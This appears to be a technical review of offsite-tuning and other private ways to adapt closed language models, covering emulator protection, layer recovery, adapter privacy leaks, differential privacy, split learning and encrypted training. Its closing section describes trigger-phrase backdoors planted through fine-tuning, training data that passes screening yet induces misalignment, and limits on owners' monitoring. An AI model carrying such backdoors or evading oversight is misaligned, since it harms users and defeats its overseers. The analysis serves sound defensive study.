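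Emulators may protect larger models better. On the four tests that Yao and colleagues ran on all their models, GradOT's gap was about 5 points for OPT-1.3B, 6 for OPT-6.7B, 8 for LLaMA-7B and 9 for LLaMA-13B. Over all eight tests, the tuned emulators of OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B still beat the untouched originals, by 50.2 to 48.4 and 52.1 to 49.8. But without WebQuestions, the OPT-6.7B emulator ties with the original and the LLaMA-7B emulator falls 1.6 points behind.

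#### LLEOT: a fixed margin of loss

Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLEOT* that emulators built with existing methods often keep substantial abilities, which exposes what the model can do and invites misuse. Their method, Loss Landscape Elevation, keeps the emulator's loss a fixed margin above the original model's.

If a stands for the adapter's weights and c for the margin, the ideal is

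$$\ell_{\text{emulator}}(a)=\ell_{\text{full}}(a)+c$$

The constant c disappears from the gradient, so both models give the same directions for training the adapter. The emulator's predictions are still worse. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a margin of 1 would multiply perplexity by about 2.7.

This approach addresses the conflict more directly than deleting layers does. Zhong and colleagues report strong adaptation and less scope for misusing the emulator. But even an exact margin would constrain only a customer who trains the adapter and nothing else. A higher loss also doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. If an emulator lowers the probability of every option in a multiple-choice question by the same proportion, its loss rises but it still picks the same answer.

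### Whether further training can restore the model

Xiao and colleagues left open whether someone could reconstruct the full model, and neither *ScaleOT* nor Yao and colleagues test this. The closest evidence comes from researchers who remove layers so that models need less compute to run, and then train what is left.

Hinostroza and colleagues did this with LLaMA-3-8B. When they removed a quarter of the layers, further training almost erased the differences between careful and random choices of layers. When they removed half, the retrained models scored only 20.5 to 42.2, depending on how the layers were chosen, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The share of layers that the owner withholds therefore matters a great deal. In the 2023 experiments, that share was 31% for OPT-6.7B, 47% for BLOOM-7.1B, 50% for OPT-1.3B and 58% for GPT-2-XL.

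How much performance a model recovers after losing layers also depends on the task. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on a single graphics card. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests where it had to write out an answer, such as mathematics and programming problems.

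Training for a single task did not close the gap. After all its remaining weights were trained on school mathematics problems, the shortened Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of such problems, rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public Llama model with half its layers removed, which had then been distilled on about 94 billion tokens. Even after more fine-tuning, it reached only about half of the original model's GSM8K score. They do not conclude that recovery is impossible, and the public model's developers reported better results after further stages of training.

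The offsite-tuning studies measured the protection gap mostly on multiple-choice tests, where shortened models recover best. A determined customer might be able to close a gap of a few points on those tests. On mathematics or programming, the owner's advantage could be larger and last longer. However, Shrestha and colleagues trained their models on answers from the intact model, which a customer could get only through the owner's service, where the owner can limit access.

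Regaining a score also doesn't mean regaining the weights, since models with different weights can behave alike. Relearning withheld weights can be hard. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) describes an attempt to relearn weights withheld from the second block of Llama-3-8B's layers by imitating the model's outputs. The result had a perplexity of about 257, against 12.7 for the original. But the people who designed the defence also ran the attack, and an offsite-tuning customer starts with many complete layers.

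### A deterrent without a guarantee

The protection gap applies to a customer that follows instructions by training the adapter on data for one task, trying a few learning rates and then stopping. Nothing in the procedure prevents the customer from training the rest of the emulator too, so published tuned-emulator scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum of what a customer could achieve. A security guarantee would specify what an attacker has and can do, then set a limit on what the attacker could recover.

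*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examines a related problem, in which owners scramble a model's weights before putting it on users' devices. Its attack undid every stage of the scrambling on a small language model with close to 100% success. The paper also proposes a stronger defence, but describes its resistance as "empirical and attack-specific". No offsite-tuning study discussed so far has even tested its emulator against an attack of this kind.

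A model owner could reply that it needs no guarantee, as long as customers find the plug-in model worth paying for and reconstruction not worth the effort. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) offers some support. The study altered a 600-million-parameter model to make its weights hard to reuse, then estimated what undoing this by distillation would take. Even the lowest estimate was "not negligible beside pretraining a comparable model outright", so an attacker might prefer to train its own model. The set-up differs from offsite-tuning, though, and a customer satisfied with the emulator has no need to reconstruct anything.

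The emulator is most convincing as a deterrent when the full model is large, the owner withholds about half of it, and the task involves several steps of reasoning. It is least convincing for image classification and simple question answering, where a customer who used the emulator instead of the full model would lose a few points of accuracy at most. That customer would also avoid the owner's fees and wouldn't have to send the owner any queries. The gap measurements don't compare the lost accuracy with these benefits. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, says there is no systematic way to weigh the owner's protection against the customer's privacy and costs, and proposes measures for doing so.

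Deterrence also has to work on every customer. If one of them publishes its emulator, the owner cannot take back the layers it contains.

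## What stays private for the data owner, and the other ways to adapt a closed model

With offsite-tuning, the data owner's examples stay on its own machines during training, but the method offers little other privacy protection. The data owner trains an adapter on those examples and returns it to the model owner, so the adapter may reveal something about them. Anyone who uses the finished model also has to send new inputs to the model owner.

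Xiao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adapts a language model to its patient records and then uses it to write personalized medical reports. The records stay in the hospital during adaptation. But the full model runs only at its owner's site, so the hospital must send a patient's details there to get a report. The researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out leaks through the adapter, and they refer readers to other methods for privacy during use.

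### What the returned adapter may reveal

The model owner has the original weights of the adapter's layers, so it can subtract them from the returned adapter to see exactly what training changed. It also built the emulator, so it can combine the two to recreate the model that the hospital trained on its records. Attacks that work on other fine-tuned models should therefore be possible here too.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the training data included it. That alone can be sensitive: if the hospital trained on the records of HIV patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. The simplest attack guesses "yes" when the tuned model's loss on the record is low, but this confuses training examples with text that is easy to predict. A better one measures how much the loss fell during fine-tuning:

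$$\text{score}(x)=\ell_{\text{original}}(x)-\ell_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

Suppose a routine sentence has a loss of 1.0 before tuning and 0.9 after, while an unusual case history goes from 4.0 to 2.5. The case history still has the higher loss, but its score, the drop in loss, is 1.5 compared with 0.1 for the routine sentence, so it is more likely to be a training example.

*LoRA-Leak* (2025) brings together fifteen membership attacks on LoRA-tuned models and improves six established ones by using the original model as a reference. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, warn that public base models give attackers a reliable reference and create "nearly unavoidable risks". Offsite-tuning keeps the base model from the public, but the model owner has it and also receives the tuned adapter.

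Training only part of the model doesn't necessarily protect the training data. Du and colleagues describe a study in which training only a model's output head leaked more about which examples were in the training data than training the whole model did. In another, on clinical language models, attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Other researchers extracted the training text itself by comparing the probabilities a model gave each token before and after an update.

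These attacks don't always work well. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, notes that membership inference on large language models is often barely better than chance. Rane tested an easier task, identifying the kind of data used to train a LoRA adapter. Rane trained 36 adapters for one small model on 18 public datasets from five areas, including medicine, code and mathematics. A classifier then predicted the area of adapters trained on datasets it had not seen. Its accuracy was 42% using summary statistics of the weights, 61% using the model's internal activations and 64% using its answers to neutral prompts, compared with 20% by chance. The result for weights is uncertain, since the more conservative of Rane's two confidence intervals includes chance.

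The classifier did far better at recognizing a dataset when it had been trained on other adapters from that dataset. Using the adapters' weights, it was right every time, even when the adapters had trained on largely different samples of the same dataset. A model owner normally has no other adapters trained on the hospital's records, and it already knows that its customer is a hospital. But it might learn something about the patients as a group. Rane cites earlier work that recovered statistics such as patient demographics from fine-tuned language models.

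A dishonest model owner could go further, because it supplies everything the hospital trains. In *MineGrad* (2026), the attacker tampers with both the pre-trained model and the LoRA modules, and then recovers the fine-tuning data from gradients. Offsite-tuning makes this particular attack harder because the owner doesn't see the gradient of each step. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, it sees only their sum over all T steps:

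$$A_{\text{returned}}-A_{\text{sent}}=-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

The model owner could read off the gradient after one training step, but after thousands of steps the contributions of individual records overlap. Du and colleagues describe an attack called PreCurious that needs no gradients. It prepares a model so that later fine-tuning memorizes more of the private data. The hospital would struggle to detect this tampering in an emulator, because an emulator is already a damaged model.

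Of these recent studies, only the one by Liu and colleagues, who developed PrivTune, reports attacks on offsite-tuning. They tried six attacks on ScaleOT and FedBiOT. On financial news sentences, attacks that guess private attributes succeeded about half the time against ScaleOT. It is hard to tell what this means for the hospital, because the attacks use activations or gradients that a customer sends during training, and in offsite-tuning the customer sends neither. Liu and colleagues do not explain what their attacker saw instead, and the success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing alone would succeed.

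There is good reason to expect the returned adapter to leak some information about the hospital's data, but no one has directly measured how much. Until someone does so by attacking a real adapter, the hospital should treat the adapter as sensitive.

### What differential privacy would add

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. The original method does not include it. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible adapters. The definition requires

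$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. If we ignore δ, an attacker who starts out 50% confident that a record is in the data can become at most 73% confident when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which barely constrains the attacker.

The usual way to do this is to change the training step. The program computes a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, adds random noise to the total and then updates the weights. The hospital could do all this itself, without the model owner changing anything. The guarantee would still hold whatever the owner later did with the adapter, including putting it into the full model.

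The noise added for differential privacy usually lowers accuracy, and early attempts on language models lowered it a lot. Du and colleagues report that later methods made the drop considerably smaller and that differential privacy works well with LoRA, which a customer can already use inside the adapter. But the offsite-tuning experiments did not include differential privacy, so it is unclear how the added noise would combine with the emulator's gradient errors.

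Even a strong differential privacy guarantee would leave gaps. It applies to one record, so a patient with ten records gets much weaker protection unless the hospital counts all ten as one unit. It doesn't hide facts about the patients as a group, or protect patients whose details the hospital sends to the model later. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which differential privacy reduced the extraction of personal information but didn't eliminate it.

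### New patients' data

Xiao and colleagues suggest that people could adapt a model to their personal information on their own devices, without sending data to a server, and then have it write their emails. The training does keep their data on the device. To write the emails, however, they would need either the plug-in model, which runs on the model owner's server, or the tuned emulator, which runs on their device but is weaker.

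In *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang give offsite-tuning a leakage score of 100 out of 100 during use, because the model owner receives the user's text. They mark leakage during training as "N/A", since the two parties exchange no activations or gradients, but they did not test attacks on the adapter that the data owner returns.

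Their alternative, offline GuardedTuning, trains the same way but leaves the finished adapter with the customer. To use the model, the hospital runs the first layers itself, sends the activations to the owner, gets back the output of the real middle layers, and runs the last layers. The owner never receives the adapter, which also prevents the leak through its weights.

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that fine-tuning changes layers so little that the model owner can decode activations with its original copies. GuardedTuning therefore trains the first layers to make their output less like their input. On OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, attacks then reconstructed text that scored 20 to 38 out of 100 for overlap with the original, compared with 83 to 93 for an undefended system that also sends activations. However, the overlap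 score treats a patient's name like any other word, so text that scores 30 could still include the name. Accuracy was at most 1.3 points lower than with ordinary offsite-tuning. The design also needs a round trip to the model owner for every token the model writes.

### Fine-tuning services, split learning and encrypted training

The simplest alternative is the model owner's fine-tuning service, where the customer has to rely on the model owner's promises. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI says it deletes user data within 30 days, but they doubt this is enough for customers with sensitive data.

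#### Split learning

Split learning trains with the real middle layers over a live connection. In the version closest to offsite-tuning, the customer holds the first and last layers. At every training step, it sends activations to the model owner, receives the output of the middle layers, and computes the loss. Gradients then travel the same route in reverse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that this doubles the traffic compared with a simpler version, in which the customer holds only the first layers and sends the owner its labels. But a language model's labels are the training text shifted by one token, so sending them would reveal the text.

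With split learning, the model owner doesn't have to release an emulator, and the gradients are exact. In the GuardedTuning tests on OPT-6.7B, split learning scored 0.3 to 3.0 points higher than offsite-tuning when both trained the same six layers. But it needed far more communication on large datasets. For OPT-1.3B, offsite-tuning transferred 3.5 GB on every task, while split learning transferred 13 to 15 GB on three tasks and 326 GB on the fourth.

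The main privacy risk in split learning comes from the activations the data owner sends out. Jin and colleagues attacked undefended split learning on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets, one of which contained mental health conversations. Their strongest attack reconstructed the private text almost word for word, with overlap scores of 0.95 to 1.00. Adding noise to the activations mostly failed, because noise strong enough to stop the model owner from decoding the text also stops the model from learning it. Their defence, PrivPair, scrambles the activations before they are sent and uses a second small network to repair what comes back. It reduced the strongest attack's scores to between 0 and 0.27 and made training take about 40% longer.

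PrivTune does rely on noise, and its results look better. The customer runs the first few layers and adds noise chosen to disguise each token, while the model owner trains LoRA modules in the remaining layers. With Llama-3 on film reviews, the strongest noise cut the success rate of text reconstruction from 82.6% to 8.3% and lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 89.8%. Jin and colleagues did not test PrivTune, so it is unclear whether it would withstand their attacks.

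PrivTune also used less of the customer's memory in this test, 6.8 GB compared with 31.5 GB for ScaleOT. Liu and colleagues report less traffic too, at 2.0 GB per pass through the data against 4.4 GB. But PrivTune's split learning repeats its traffic on every pass, so if ScaleOT's 4.4 GB is mostly the one-off transfer of layers, the traffic advantage disappears by the third pass.

#### Encrypted training

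Secure multi-party computation lets two parties calculate with numbers that neither can see. It splits each secret number into two random-looking shares, one for each party. For example, 7 could become 45 and 62, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Each party can add its shares by itself, but the parties must communicate to multiply two secret numbers.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, fine-tune a language model this way, including the gradient calculations, to protect the adapter as well as the data. They point out that offsite-tuning leaves the adapter with the data owner, who trains it. That suits the hospital, but not a provider that regards the adapter as its own product and wants to be the only one with it. Hiding the weights isn't enough to protect the adapter. In another privacy-preserving system, the activations from one batch of 32 examples let the data owner build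 a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs.

VeilTune nearly matched ordinary training on film reviews, with 86.4% accuracy against 86.7%. But for 32 training examples and RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, it needed 3.9 TB of traffic per party and took 2.5 hours on a fast local network, or almost 28 hours on a slower long-distance one.

VeilTune also doesn't solve the hospital's original problem, because its base model is public. A secret base model would add overhead, since multiplying by secret weights requires communication that public weights don't. The provider still receives the finished adapter. Xie and colleagues don't address attacks on it, and Jin and colleagues likewise don't address attacks on the model updates that their customers upload.

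| Method | Who sees the training examples | Who sees the model's weights | Who keeps the trained part | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Customer and model owner | Model owner | Model owner | Trusting the owner with the data |
| Offsite-tuning | Customer, though the adapter may leak | Customer gets the adapter layers and an emulator | Both | Local training, often lower accuracy |
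| Split learning | Customer, but undefended activations reveal the text | Customer gets a few layers | Varies with the design | A constant connection and heavy traffic |
| Encrypted training (VeilTune) | Customer, though the adapter may leak | Everyone, since the base model is public | Provider | Hours of computing and terabytes of traffic |

Offsite-tuning is the most practical of the three private methods for a hospital that mainly wants to keep its records from being read during training, because it sends no activations and needs no permanent connection. Its advantage over split learning shrinks once the model is in use, unless the hospital adds protection at that stage too.

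### What was on offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, the best-known such service for closed models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, only those that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start new training. Existing customers can do so until January 6, 2027.

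Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It scheduled several of these retirements for October 23, 2026, including the tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and recommended newer untuned models as replacements. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer noted that ordinary supervised fine-tuning was already limited to versions of GPT-4.1.

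In offsite-tuning, an adapter consists of altered layers from one particular model, so when the owner retires that model, the customer needs a new emulator and has to train again.

The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service leaves room for another way to adapt closed models, but it isn't a sign of strong demand. A company that no longer wants to run ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to offer a version that requires building emulators and releasing some of its model's layers. The offsite-tuning experiments can't show whether any owner would agree to this, because they all used models whose weights were already public.

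### What the model owner can no longer inspect

Keeping the hospital's data private makes oversight harder. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can check the uploaded examples and refuse harmful ones. In offsite-tuning it receives only weights, so it has to judge the training by testing the plug-in model. Inspecting the data is also imperfect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

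Tests can miss harmful behavior. Du and colleagues describe attacks in which a few malicious training examples make a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. A model owner that doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to test it, but can at least monitor the plug-in model's inputs and outputs while customers use it. Offline GuardedTuning would prevent this monitoring because the owner would see neither the adapter nor readable text. Its privacy protections would therefore also shield customers with bad intentions.

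The model owner has no control over the tuned emulator. Releasing an emulator falls between running a hosted service, where the owner can block requests and close accounts, and publishing the weights, where it can do neither. An offsite-tuning customer depends on the owner for the full model, but can train the emulator on anything and run it unobserved. The owner can reject the returned adapter but cannot recall copies of the emulator, and copies of a more capable emulator could do more harm.
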